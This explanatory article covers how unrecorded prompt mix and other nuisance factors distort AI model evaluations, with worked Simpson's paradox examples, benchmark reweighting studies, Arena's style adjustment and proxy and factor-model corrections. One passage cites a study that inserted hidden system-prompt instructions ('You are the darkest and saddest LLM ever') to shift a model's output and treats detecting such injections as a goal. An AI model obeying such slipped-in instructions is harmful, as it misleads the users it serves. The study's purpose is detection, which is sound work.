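# Recovering unlabelled nuisance factors, such as the mix of prompts, in AI model evaluation

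## How an unrecorded prompt mix distorts an evaluation

An evaluation of an AI model measures how well the model does some kind of work. Usually, an evaluator sends a language model a set of prompts (questions or instructions), grades each answer and reports the average grade. Developers check these averages before releasing a new version, buyers use them to compare products, and public leaderboards use them to rank models. The average depends on the model, but also on which prompts were in the test, how they were worded, and who or what graded the answers. A *nuisance factor* is a property of the evaluation data that affects the measurements but is not what the evaluator wants to measure.

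A nuisance factor is fairly easy to deal with if someone has recorded it. For example, an evaluator who knows which prompts are hard can compare two models separately on the hard and easy ones. Quite often nobody has recorded the factor, and the evaluator has to infer it from whatever data remain. One factor that very often goes unrecorded is the *prompt mix*, the proportions of different kinds of prompts in a set of evaluation data. Each kind is a *subgroup*, a class of prompts or cases on which a model behaves similarly, whether or not anyone has labelled it. Arithmetic word problems might form a subgroup, and so might questions that need two subtractions in a row, which no benchmark tags.

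### Two logs and a misleading average

Suppose a company keeps two logs of graded answers, one from model A and one from model B. Every prompt is either easy or hard, but neither log has a column that records which. An observer who could see the missing column would find this:

| | Easy: share | Easy: correct | Hard: share | Hard: correct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log A | 80% | 90% | 20% | 40% | 80% |
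| Log B | 40% | 93% | 60% | 46% | 64.8% |

The last column follows from the others by an identity:

average score = sum over subgroups of (share of the subgroup × score on the subgroup)

For log A, that gives 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 = 80, and for log B, it gives 0.4 × 93 + 0.6 × 46 = 64.8. The identity holds for any split of the prompts into non-overlapping groups and requires no statistical assumptions.

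Model B beats model A by 3 points on easy prompts and by 6 points on hard ones, but its overall score is 15.2 points lower. The company sees only the overall scores in the last column, so it would probably keep model A, the worse model.

Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson's 1951 paper, although Scientific American's *How a statistical paradox can make research findings fall apart* traces it to Karl Pearson in 1899. In the best-known case, from the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of male graduate applicants and 35% of female ones, yet women had a higher admission rate than men in four of the six largest departments. Women had tended to apply to the departments that rejected most applicants. The two logs have the same structure, with models in place of the sexes and difficulty in place of departments.

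How much of the 15.2 points comes from the prompts, and how much from the models? One could ask what A would have scored on B's mix. The answer is 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 40 = 60, so the change of mix alone costs A 20 points, and B then leads by 4.8. But one could equally put B on A's mix, where it would score 83.6. Now the mix accounts for 18.8 points and B leads by 3.6. Neither starting point has a better claim than the other, and a reasonable compromise is to average the two, which amounts to this:

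- composition effect = sum of (change in share × mean of the two scores) = (−0.4 × 91.5) + (0.4 × 43) = −19.4
- within-subgroup difference = sum of (mean of the two shares × change in score) = (0.6 × 3) + (0.4 × 6) = +4.2

The *composition effect* is the part of a difference between two average scores that comes from different prompt mixes. Here it is more than four times as large as the real difference between the models and has the opposite sign. The two add up to the −15.2 difference between the average scores.

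This arithmetic cannot be done without the missing column. Log B would also average 64.8% if B had answered A's mix and got 71% of the easy prompts and 40% of the hard ones right, in which case B really would be the worse model.

### Confounders, mediators and noise

A nuisance factor becomes a *confounder*, and biases a comparison, when it differs between the things being compared. If both logs had contained 80% easy prompts, difficulty would still have affected both scores, but B would have come out ahead.

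An evaluator should not adjust for every difference between two logs, because the models cause some of those differences. If B writes longer answers than A, and graders like long answers, then length is a *mediator*, a step through which the model affects its score. Adjusting for length removes part of B's effect on the score.

The drug trial in the Scientific American article shows why the distinction matters. The drug does better than a placebo over all patients, but worse among men and worse among women. A drug cannot change a patient's sex, so sex cannot be a mediator here, and the subgroup figures look like the better guide. The article's conclusion that there is no universal answer to which result a regulator should believe therefore seems too cautious for this case. If the subgroups were instead patients with high and low blood pressure *after* treatment, the overall figure might well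 be the one to trust, since the drug could work by lowering blood pressure.

Some factors in real evaluations are harder to classify as nuisances. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), a paper about the make-up of AI benchmarks, includes a test in which models had to put their final answer inside a box so that a script could find it. For Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, the script found no answer in 97.99% of the Korean responses, against 13.33% of the English ones. The researchers first marked all of these as wrong because they considered following an instruction in Korean to be part of working in Korean. Later they rescored everything with a more forgiving script. An evaluator measuring the model's knowledge of Korean law would call the box a nuisance, but someone about to build a Korean product on the model might not. Either way, the missing boxes result from the model's own behaviour,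 unlike a higher share of hard questions in a log.

The model usually doesn't affect which prompts it receives, because each prompt is written before its answer, but long conversations are an exception. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, treats a deployed model's interactions as a chain in which each prompt may depend on everything that came before it. A user who gets a poor first answer may well ask a second, simpler question, in which case the model has partly determined the mix of later prompts. Opening prompts are therefore a cleaner basis for comparison.

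Different wordings of the same question produce somewhat different scores, and if the wordings vary at random, the result is noise. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimated the size of this noise on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. Across four wordings, accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3%. The terms for wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the estimated score, while differences between questions within the same subject category accounted for 72.2%. Wording can have a much larger effect than this. Messing cites earlier work in which formatting choices alone spread accuracy over 76 points. An evaluator can reduce this kind of noise, whatever its size, by averaging over more wordings.

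Nothing of the sort works on the composition effect. With 10,000 answers in each log, the ordinary 95% confidence interval for the gap between A and B is −15.2 ± 1.2 points. That is a narrow interval around a number with the wrong sign, and more answers would only make it narrower. (Wording also stops being noise if all of log A went through one prompt template and all of log B through another. Then it is a confounder too.)

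### Where the label goes missing

The two logs are an example of the most obvious setting, *usage logs*, which record what people asked a deployed model and what it answered. Users choose what to ask, and they ask different things during term time, after a product launch, or once they hear that a model is good at code. Two models that serve different customers will have different mixes from the first day. No test designer assigned the prompts to categories, so they never had category labels.

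A fixed benchmark gives every model the same questions, but its name still doesn't show what mix of questions it contains. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* pooled 54 existing benchmarks, with about 839,000 items in ten languages, into a collection called BenchHub, and trained a classifier to label each item by subject, by the skill it requires and by whether it concerns a particular culture. Of the English items, 65.1% fell outside the advertised subjects of their benchmark. Benchmarks with similar purposes also contained different mixes of subjects. Among three general-purpose tests, humanities and social science made up 25.5% of the questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, but more than half of those in MMLU and in MixEval.

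Sometimes the prompt mix confounds a comparison. English MMLU leans towards humanities and social science, while 76.1% of its Korean counterpart, KMMLU, is science and technology. A model that scores lower on KMMLU may be weaker in Korean or weaker in engineering, and the two averages are not enough to tell which. Subject labels help, but the classifier that assigned them was right for 87.1% of the items in a validation set. And if Messing's figures for MMLU are any guide, most of the variation between questions is within subject categories, where the labels don't help.

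The third, less familiar setting is the study of a neural network's *activations*, the long vectors of numbers it computes while processing a text. Researchers collect sets of these vectors to find out how the network works internally. They might, for example, compare activations from before and after further training and attribute the difference to the training. The same identity applies, since the mean of a set of vectors is the sum of each subgroup's share times its mean vector. If one number in the vector averages 2 on easy prompts and 5 on hard ones, its mean is 2.6 with log A's mix and 3.8 with log B's, an increase of almost half even though the network is the same. Anyone who has the saved vectors but not the prompts has no direct way to tell that the increase came from the mix.

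### What identical prompts fix, and what they leave

Giving both models the same prompts removes the confounding, because it makes the composition effect zero. If a share *e* of the prompts is easy, model B's lead over model A is 3*e* + 6(1 − *e*) points, which is positive for any *e*.

However, the size of the lead still depends on *e*, and is 3.6 points on log A's mix and 4.8 on log B's. This matters little if one model is better on every type of prompt, but if each model is better on some types, the mix determines which one scores higher overall.

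BenchHub tested how often this matters by running 100 simulations with 15 open-weight models. It drew test sets of 1,000 items from a pool of 32,954 English items and another of 21,541 Korean ones, using four sampling methods: at random, stratified by subject, with the subject mix of MixEval, and with the subject mix of Chatbot Arena. A model's accuracy moved by an average of 3.39 percentage points between methods in English and 4.95 in Korean. The largest shifts were 4.95 points in English and 7.25 in Korean. (These figures do not quite match the paper's own table of English scores, where Qwen3-14B moves by 5.3 points, so they are best read as approximate.) The difference between a model's ranks under two sampling methods was statistically significant in 53.3% of the English comparisons and 54.4% of the Korean ones.

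For five of the stronger models, *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* gives these English accuracies, in percent:

| Model | Random | Stratified | Chatbot Arena mix | MixEval mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 73.4 | 70.4 | 72.7 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 72.6 | 69.3 | 74.4 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.3 | 64.2 | 67.2 | 66.0 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 67.3 | 64.0 | 67.8 | 65.3 |
| Llama-3-70B | 67.4 | 63.8 | 66.8 | 66.7 |

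Qwen3-30B ranks first only under the Chatbot Arena mix. Three different models rank third, depending on the mix. The bottom three models in the full list stay in the same order under every mix. So the mix changes the order of models that are already close rather than the whole ranking, but close models are the ones people most want a leaderboard to rank.

The top-ranked model changes because the models are strong in different subjects. Qwen3-30B answers 84.7% of technology questions correctly, against 75.1% for Qwen3-Next-80B, but in humanities and social science Qwen3-Next-80B leads by 72.3% to 69.8%. On a test made up of only these two subjects, Qwen3-30B would lead if more than about 21% of the questions were on technology. Other pairs also change order. Among all pairs of the 15 models, 29.5% swap places between science questions and questions on art and sports.

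An earlier study, *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues, 2024), reached a similar conclusion without subject labels. It recorded how well each of a set of models did on each prompt in four benchmarks. On three of them, prompts on which the same models succeeded and failed formed much tighter clusters than in shuffled data. The silhouette score, which measures how tight and well separated clusters are and has a maximum of 1, was between 0.52 and 0.61 on these three, against 0.21 to 0.29 after shuffling. On the fourth, the news summarisation task CNN/Daily Mail, it was barely higher than chance (0.25 against 0.21). Reweighting the prompts based on these clusters moved some models by as many as five places in the ranking.

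They also drew 100,000 sets of random weights, one weight per prompt. Accuracy moved by up to 10% on three benchmarks and by up to 3% on CNN/Daily Mail. The top two models changed places in about half of the draws on ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another, and effectively never on CNN/Daily Mail. These results are weaker evidence about prompt mix than the shifts under cluster-based weights, because each prompt is weighted independently, regardless of its kind, which mostly reproduces ordinary sampling error. For 1,200 prompts and a model that gets half of them right, such weights give accuracy a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so 100,000 draws would span 10 points or more even if the prompts had no subgroups. The frequent reversals on ANLI mean that the top two models are close to tied.

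Ailem and colleagues also found that, on ANLI, prompts with similar text did not produce similar patterns of success and failure. Prompts did produce similar patterns when people had given similar reasons for a model's mistake, for example that it "might not know math". The prompts in a real subgroup may therefore have no obvious similarity in wording, which is a problem for methods that find subgroups by clustering prompts.

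Even in a fair test, the result can depend on the mix of prompts. Ailem and colleagues argue, plausibly, that no mix is right for everyone, because the right one depends on what the user wants the model for. A law firm and a maths tutor, for example, should weight the same answers differently, but they can't do so without knowing which kind of prompt each answer belongs to.

### Why an alarm does not name its cause

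The same ambiguity affects people who only want to know whether the model they use has changed. Companies that sell access to a model over the internet sometimes update it without notice. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) proposes an inexpensive way to detect such updates. The user sends the model a fixed list of requests for invented reviews, news stories and tweets, does so again later, and computes simple features of the two batches of text, such as word count or how positive the language is. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then checks whether the two sets of values for a feature plausibly come from the same distribution. In one experiment, both batches were blends of text from an older and a newer OpenAI model, and the newer model's share differed by only 3 percentage points. With 11,000 texts in each batch, the test detected the difference from word count alone in 97% of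 trials.

The researchers then ran the test on an unchanged model. They had Llama 3 70B write three sets of 3,000 book reviews, and altered only the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message. One version told the model to ignore the next sentence, which read "You are the darkest and saddest LLM ever." The mean sentiment of the reviews, on a scale from −1 to +1, fell from 0.584 to 0.420. A version about the "brightest and happiest" model also lowered it, to 0.480. In both cases the test rejected the hypothesis of a common source, with a p-value of around 10⁻²⁵. Dima and colleagues reasonably count this as a success, because they wanted to catch people who slip hidden instructions into a prompt. But for someone testing whether the *model* has changed, the result is a false positive, because the weights were the same.

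A shift in the prompt mix can set off the same alarm. For example, a model might write 100 words in reply to easy prompts and 300 words in reply to hard ones. If users drift from log A's mix to log B's, the share of 300-word answers rises from 20% to 60%. The share also rises to 60% if the users stay the same but an update makes the model write 300 words on half of the easy prompts. Both changes produce the same distribution of lengths, so neither a larger sample nor a better statistic could tell them apart.

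Xie adds more possible sources of drift in a deployed system, which may come from the prompts, the model, the documents the system retrieves, its tools, or the policy that governs what it refuses. Dima and colleagues rule out the prompts as a source by writing them themselves and keeping them fixed. A company could do the same by sending its own fixed test prompts every day alongside the real traffic. It could then tell whether something behind the interface had changed, but not how well the model now serves its customers, who ask different questions. To measure that, it needs the live log and an estimate of what kinds of prompts are in it.

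## Proxy features: observable stand-ins for the missing label

A log without a difficulty column usually still contains the prompts, their time stamps, and perhaps a few details about the customer. An evaluator can use these to compute a *proxy feature*, an observed quantity, such as prompt length, that carries information about the unrecorded factor. If hard prompts tend to be longer, the company with logs A and B could compare its two models on short prompts, then on long ones, and hope that grouping by length accounts for most of the difference in difficulty between the logs.

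### What makes a proxy usable

A usable proxy must depend on the nuisance factor and must not be affected by the difference under study, which here is which model answered. A coin toss for each prompt fails the first condition, because splitting a log by the toss would leave both halves with roughly the original mix of prompts. The grade depends heavily on difficulty, but it fails the second condition because it also depends on the model. Comparing A and B only on correct answers would show a tie at 100%.

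The proxy also has to relate to difficulty in the same way in both logs. Suppose A's customers type on phones and B's type on computers. A's prompts will be shorter at every level of difficulty, so a 50-word prompt in log A will tend to be harder than a 50-word prompt in log B. Neither model caused this difference, but it biases a comparison of the models on prompts of equal length.

These are the usual candidates:

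| Feature | Why it may track the kind of prompt | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt length | Hard tasks often take longer to describe | People paste in long documents with simple requests |
| Language | Customers in different countries ask for different things | In many logs nearly every prompt is in one language |
| Format, such as code blocks | It picks out programming or exam questions | Other text can contain the same symbols |
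| Topic words | "Integral" suggests mathematics | Every subject has easy and hard questions |
| Embedding coordinates | They capture similar meanings that word lists miss | Similar meaning need not imply similar difficulty |
| Time of day, or date | Students and office workers are online at different hours | Two logs from different months have no dates in common |

(An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.)

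According to the *Leaderboard Changelog* of Arena, the voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena, the site tightened its coding category in October 2025 because the category had picked up prompts that merely resembled code, such as text with markdown formatting. A month earlier, a popular new image generator had drawn so much traffic that image requests appeared in the data for a different leaderboard, whose models could not produce images, so the date carried information about the prompt mix at least that month.

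Topic words and embeddings are probably weaker proxies for difficulty than they look, because questions on the same subject or with similar wording can differ a lot in difficulty, as the MMLU and ANLI results showed.

### Why the answer is a risky place to look

Every candidate in the table is a *prompt-side feature*, which an evaluator can compute without looking at the answer. *Response-side features* come from the answer and include its length, layout and tone, and whether the model refused. They can reflect the prompt, since a model may well write more when a question is hard. The model also influences all of them, so any of them may be a mediator, and adjusting for a mediator can remove a model's whole lead.

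For example, suppose two models answer the same prompts. Answers that include working are long, and 90% of them are correct. Answers without working are short, and 60% of them are correct. These rates are the same for both models. The first model shows its working on 20% of prompts and the second on 60%, so they score 66% and 78%. Because the models tie among answers of the same length, adjusting for length reduces the second model's 12-point lead to zero, even though it did answer 12 more prompts in every hundred correctly.

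More elaborate methods can fail in the same way. *Causal Inference with Latent Variables* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2024) reviews methods that try to separate the confounders from everything else in a mixed collection of proxies. Many of these methods look for variables that correlate with both the treatment (here, the choice of model) and the outcome. A variable that the treatment has changed can also correlate with both, so these methods fail when the collection contains one.

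### Arena's adjustment for style

Arena has the best-known adjustment for response-side features. Its visitors vote between two anonymous answers to the same prompt, so neither model gets an easier prompt. But voters might reward an answer's appearance as well as its content. *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, describes an attempt to separate the two effects.

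Arena had been ranking models with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength and predicts votes from the difference between two strengths. LMSYS added four style terms:

probability that the left model wins = σ(strength of left − strength of right + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. The four *z* values compare the two answers on length, markdown headers, bold text and lists. Each is the difference between the answers' counts divided by the sum of those counts, so a difference of 20 tokens (word fragments) gives 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40. LMSYS then normalises these values so that the coefficients γ are comparable, and fits the strengths and the coefficients together by logistic regression.

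Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If the normalisation sets each standard deviation to one, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win about 56% of votes between equally strong models. That advantage is modest in a single vote but enough to reorder a leaderboard where many models have similar scores. With all four features in the regression, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

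The length coefficient does not necessarily measure a bias in the voters, because a model's longer answers may also be its better ones. LMSYS acknowledges this, and gives the example of a reasoning question where a step-by-step explanation could make an answer both longer and better. The regression does address the simpler objection that better models also happen to write more. It gives each model its own strength, so the coefficient comes largely from how the gap in length varied across votes between the same two models. The LMSYS post proposes randomised trials of length and formatting, which would be a much better test of voter bias.

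A later post from Arena added two features, the number of emojis and the answer's tone, which a language model rated on a five-class scale from very negative to very positive. After this adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking and Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of votes, which might reflect a bias towards flattery. But very negative answers also beat neutral ones, in 54% of votes, probably because some users had asked the model to "roast" them, according to Arena. A harsh tone is part of a good answer to that request, so an adjustment that treats tone as separate from quality penalises the model for following the instruction.

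Arena still publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without the style adjustment. In August 2025 it made the unadjusted version the default for search, because style affected votes there differently than in ordinary chat. This suggests that each style coefficient is an average over kinds of prompts and would change with the prompt mix.

In May 2026 Arena also began counting votes from ordinary one-model chats that it had converted into two-model contests. It added two terms to the regression, one for voters' tendency in these contests to prefer the model on the left, and one for the advantage of a model from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns of the chat. Both terms describe how the contest was set up, so they are much less likely to remove real differences in quality than terms that describe how the answer looked. The new votes also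 involved longer, harder prompts and more coding. Neither term adjusts for that, so a model that is relatively good at such prompts may gain from the change.

People disagree about whether style is a nuisance. One reason to treat it as one is that developers can train for it. In April 2025, Arena said Meta should have made clearer that the experimental Maverick was a version customised "to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that AI judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment, though this is only indirect evidence about human voters. On the other hand, a well-organised answer is easier to use, and a longer one may contain something the reader needed.

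The adjusted score seems best read as an estimate of how a model would do if its answers matched its rivals' in length and layout. This is useful to a company that will impose its own format anyway, but it doesn't measure ability independently of style, and Arena is right to publish both the adjusted and unadjusted scores.

### Choosing proxies without labels

An evaluator who had difficulty labels for even a few hundred prompts could check directly which features predict them. Without any labels, the choice has to rest on other grounds:

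1. Keep only prompt-side features. In long conversations, that means the opening prompt only.
2. Drop features that hardly vary. If 99% of 10,000 prompts are in English, splitting by language barely changes the comparison, and the remaining 100 prompts give an accuracy with a margin of error of about 10 points.
3. Drop features that duplicate one another or that separate the logs completely. Character count and word count are nearly the same measurement. A server name that occurs in only one log leaves nothing to compare it with.
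4. Test the remaining features on a *negative control*, a measurement that the nuisance factor can affect but the difference under study cannot.
5. Fix the list before looking at the adjusted gap between the models.

The proxies to drop in the third step are those that make the same mistakes. Correlation alone is not a reason to drop one, because two good proxies for difficulty should be correlated. Redundant features also make coefficients hard to interpret. In the Arena regression, the coefficient for lists rises from 0.031 to 0.111 when LMSYS leaves length out, presumably because long answers tend to contain more lists. Zhu and colleagues note that adjusting for a variable that affects only the treatment can make the estimate noisier, while adjusting for one that affects only the outcome can make it more precise.

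Negative controls are well established in genetics, where hidden differences between laboratory batches can affect thousands of measurements at once. In *Unifying and Generalizing Methods for Removing Unwanted Variation Based on Negative Controls*, Gerard and Stephens (2017) split 20 samples of gene activity at random into two groups of ten, so that no gene had any real association with the grouping. They did this three times, and each time the p-values across genes were far from the even spread expected by chance. One explanation is a hidden factor that affects many genes and happens to differ between the two groups.

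A negative control in this field is a gene that researchers assume in advance is unrelated to what they are studying. If its activity still differs between the groups being compared, something else must be causing the difference. Gerard and Stephens use many such genes together in a factor model to estimate the unwanted variation.

The company with the two logs could make a negative control by sending the opening prompts from both logs to a third model, C, and grading the answers the same way. Suppose C gets 85% of easy prompts right and 35% of hard ones. It will then score 75% on log A's prompts and 55% on log B's. Because the choice between A and B cannot affect how C does, the 20-point gap can only come from the prompts. If the company compares C's scores within each level of a good proxy, most of this gap should disappear.

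A gap suggests that the mix differs, but the absence of a gap suggests that the mix is the same only if the prompts that are hard for A and B are also hard for C. If every prompt were easy for C, there would be no gap whatever the mix.

The last step in the list is needed because an analyst who tries six proxies will get six adjusted gaps, and the one that matches expectations will look like the one that worked. LMSYS opens its post by asking why Claude ranks so low "when anecdotal experience suggests otherwise". Claude 3 Opus then moves from 16th to 14th when adjusted for length alone, to 8th when adjusted for markdown alone, and to 10th when adjusted for both. Someone sure that Opus deserved a high rank could have reported only the markdown adjustment. LMSYS published all three results, which is a good remedy when nobody fixed the list of proxies in advance.

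### What a noisy proxy leaves behind

Even a proxy that passes every check can give badly wrong results if it is noisy. Suppose the company labels short prompts "easy" and long ones "hard", and that this length label is right for 80% of the easy prompts and 80% of the hard ones, in both logs. The label meets both conditions for a usable proxy, and 80% sounds respectable. Stratifying by it gives this:

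| | Log A: share | Log A: truly easy | Log A: correct | Log B: share | Log B: truly easy | Log B: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled easy | 68% | 94.1% | 87.1% | 44% | 72.7% | 80.2% |
| Labelled hard | 32% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 56% | 14.3% | 52.7% |

Model B trails by 6.9 points in one stratum and 12.3 in the other. Weighting each stratum by its average share across the two logs, as before, gives an adjusted gap of (0.56 × −6.9) + (0.44 × −12.3), or about −9.3 points, whereas the true within-subgroup difference is +4.2.

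The "truly easy" columns, which the company cannot see, show that hard prompts make up 27% of the "easy" stratum in log B, against 6% in log A, because hard prompts were so common in log B. Within each stratum, the mix of easy and hard prompts therefore still differs between the logs, as it did before stratifying. Zhu and colleagues point out that adjusting for a noisy stand-in leaves some confounding in place, even in the simplest case, where the stand-in depends only on the confounder and noise.

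The result is also quite convincing. The raw gap was −15.2 points, so the adjustment appears to have removed the distortion and left a real difference of −9.3 points. An analyst checking for Simpson's paradox would find no reversal within the strata. Both gaps are also far larger than sampling error with 10,000 answers per log.

The adjusted gap favours B only if the label is right slightly more than 95% of the time. At 90% accuracy the gap is −4.0 points, and at 95% it is still −0.3. Even BenchHub's subject classifier was less accurate than that, and its task was easier than judging difficulty from text.

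The negative control would have revealed the problem, because model C's gap shrinks only from 20 points to 13.8 within the strata of the 80% label. The label therefore removes less than a third of the effect of the prompts. If the company knew the label's error rate, it could correct for the mixing algebraically, but finding that rate normally requires correct labels for at least a sample.

### Two noisy proxies together

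A second noisy proxy can make up for not knowing the error rate of the first. Methods of this kind are called *proximal causal inference*, and Zhu and colleagues describe two versions. Kuroki and Pearl use two independent views of the hidden confounder to work out how the proxies depend on it, which amounts to recovering their error rates. Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen showed that one can estimate the effect without recovering the error rates.

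The two logs show how the second version works. The company keeps its length label and adds a word label, based on whether the prompt contains technical terms. Suppose the word label is also right 80% of the time, and that the two labels make their mistakes independently. The company does not know the 80% figure for either. Within each stratum of the length label, it records how many prompts the word label marks as easy, and how many answers are correct:

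| | Log A: word label "easy" | Log A: correct | Log B: word label "easy" | Log B: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length label "easy" | 76.5% | 87.1% | 63.6% | 80.2% |
| Length label "hard" | 50.0% | 65.0% | 28.6% | 52.7% |

A model's accuracy in a stratum and the share of prompts that the word label marks as easy both change linearly with the hidden share of easy prompts. Accuracy is therefore a linear function of the labelled share, and the two strata give two points on that line, which determine it. For each extra percentage point of the labelled share, accuracy rises by 0.833 percentage points for model A and 0.783 for model B.

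The company can now compare both models' accuracy at the same share of prompts marked easy by the word label. Over the two logs together, that share is 56%. At 56%, A's line gives 65.0 + 6 × 0.833 = 70.0, and B's gives 52.7 + 27.4 × 0.783 = 74.2. Model B leads by 4.2 points, which equals the true difference, although each of the two labels used alone gives −9.3.

The method has several conditions:

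- The word label must have the same error rates in both logs, and its errors must be unrelated to the length label. 
- Among prompts of equal difficulty, the length label must not predict the grade.
- The word label's share must differ between the strata of the length label, or there is no line to draw.
- Each label needs at least as many values as there are kinds of prompts, so two-valued labels are not enough for three kinds.

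The 4.2-point estimate is also noisier than the raw gap. With 10,000 answers in each log, its 95% interval is about ±1.8 points, compared with ±1.2 for the raw gap. If both labels were right only 60% of the time, the interval would be about ±10 points.

With text, the hardest condition to meet is that the two labels' errors are independent. "Why is the sky dark at night?" is a hard question, but it is short and has no technical terms, so both labels would be "easy". If the word label were wrong on exactly the same prompts as the length label, the calculation would return −9.3 again, and nothing in the output would show that it had failed. Two features of the same sentence are therefore a poor pair. Pairing a text feature with something outside the text, such as the type of customer account, is more likely to meet the condition, provided that account type doesn't affect the grades in some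 other way.

Difficulty also rarely falls into just two classes. If, among the truly hard prompts, those labelled "hard" by length are harder than the rest, the length label predicts the grade even within that class, and the second condition fails. The exact recovery of 4.2 points depends on having two kinds of prompts and independent errors, which a real log will usually only approximate.

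## Principal components: inferring a factor from shared variation

Two proxies with unrelated errors were enough to correct the comparison between logs A and B, but only under strict conditions. A log usually contains many more than two measurements, and a hidden factor that affects many of them makes them rise and fall together. An evaluator can infer the factor from this shared variation without choosing the best proxy in advance.

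The starting point is a table. Each row is one logged prompt with its answer, and each column is a measurement, such as the length of the prompt, the length of the answer, the grade, or the grade that a third model gets on the same prompt. (The columns could also be a network's activations.) The usual model for such a table is:

Y = XB + ZG + E

- **Y** is the table itself, with *n* rows and *p* columns.
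- **X** is the known comparison. Here it is a single column with 0 for model A and 1 for model B.
- **B** holds the effects of interest, one per measurement: how much B would differ from A on prompts of the same kind.
- **Z** is the *latent factor*, an unobserved variable inferred from the way many measurements vary together. It has one value per row, for example the difficulty of the prompt.
- **G** holds the *loadings*, the strength with which the factor moves each measurement.
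- **E** is noise, independent from one measurement to the next.

If there are *r* hidden factors, Z has *r* columns and G has *r* rows. The model assumes that a factor moves a measurement in proportion to its loading, and by the same amount in both logs. It also assumes that nothing else links the measurements. A table that contains prompt length in both words and characters breaks the second assumption, because the two lengths would move together even if every prompt were equally difficult.

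Most of the work on this problem comes from genetics, where each row is a tissue sample and each column is the activity of one gene. The model is much older, and Gerard and Stephens trace it to a 1923 paper by Fisher and Mackenzie.

### From a table to components

A *principal component* is a weighted sum of measurements, chosen to capture as much of the data's variance as possible while being uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The simplest way to adjust for a hidden factor treats the top few components as estimates of it:

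1. **Centre.** Subtract each column's mean. It is usually sensible to divide by the column's standard deviation too, or a length in characters will swamp a grade between 0 and 1.
2. **Decompose.** A singular value decomposition writes the centred table as Y = UDVᵀ. The columns of V are the weights of the components, and UD gives each row's score on each component. The squares of the entries in D, divided by *n*, are the variances of the components (the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix).
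3. **Choose.** Decide how many components to keep.
4. **Adjust.** Regress every measurement on X and the kept scores together. The coefficient on X is the adjusted difference between the models.

This works well when the confounder is by far the strongest influence on the data. *Confounder Adjustment in Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of EIGENSTRAT, a procedure that removes the largest few components from people's genetic data because those components closely resemble differences in ancestry. Ancestry affects the whole genome, usually much more strongly than the disease under study does.

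In other data, the largest component may be the effect the researcher is looking for. Suppose half of the rows come from model A and half from model B, every measurement has noise with variance 1, and model B raises 100 of the 200 measurements by 0.4 each. A hidden factor with variance 1, unrelated to the choice of model, affects the other 100 measurements with loadings of 0.15. The difference between the models adds ¼ × 100 × 0.4² = 4 to the variance in its direction, and the hidden factor adds 100 × 0.15² = 2.25 in its own. After adding the noise variance of 1, the first component is the difference between the models, with variance 5, and the second is the hidden factor, with variance 3.25. An analyst who adjusts for the first component finds no difference on the 100 measurements that B changed, and does not remove the nuisance factor.

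Subtracting each model's own average from its rows before decomposing the table keeps the difference between the models out of the components. It also removes the difference in difficulty between the logs, because both logs then have an average score of zero on every component. Regression on these scores therefore leaves the raw differences unchanged.

In *Capturing Heterogeneity in Gene Expression Studies by Surrogate Variable Analysis*, Leek and Storey (2007) tried this repair and a second one, in which they decomposed the full table but discarded the component most correlated with the comparison. Neither was consistently accurate, and sometimes adjusting produced more bias than not adjusting.

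### Surrogate variable analysis

Leek and Storey's own solution, *surrogate variable analysis* or SVA, uses the residuals only to find out which measurements the hidden factor affects. It then goes back to the original data to estimate the factor:

1. Regress every measurement on X and keep the residuals. Decompose the residuals, and use a permutation test to find the components that have more variance than chance would produce.
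2. For each of these components, find the subset of measurements that drive it.
3. Build a *surrogate variable* for each component from the original values of that subset, in which the difference between the groups is still present.
4. Include the surrogate variables in the regression of each measurement on X, with a separate coefficient for each measurement.

The third step makes it possible to correct for confounding, because a surrogate built from the original data can have a different average in each group.

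Leek and Storey tested SVA on 1,000 simulated studies, each with 1,000 genes and 20 samples. The disease affected genes 1 to 300, and a hidden factor affected roughly genes 200 to 500. SVA found exactly one surrogate variable in 99.5% of the studies, and its correlation with the true factor averaged 0.95. SVA can evidently estimate a factor well without finding every gene the factor affects, since it identified only 30.5% of those genes and wrongly included 9.9% of the genes the factor didn't affect.

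They then made the factor correlate with the disease, at 0.5 on average. The surrogate's average correlation with the factor was still 0.94, but the standard deviation across studies rose from 0.05 to 0.22. Because a correlation cannot exceed 1, a spread this wide suggests that SVA missed the factor almost completely in a few studies, perhaps one in twenty.

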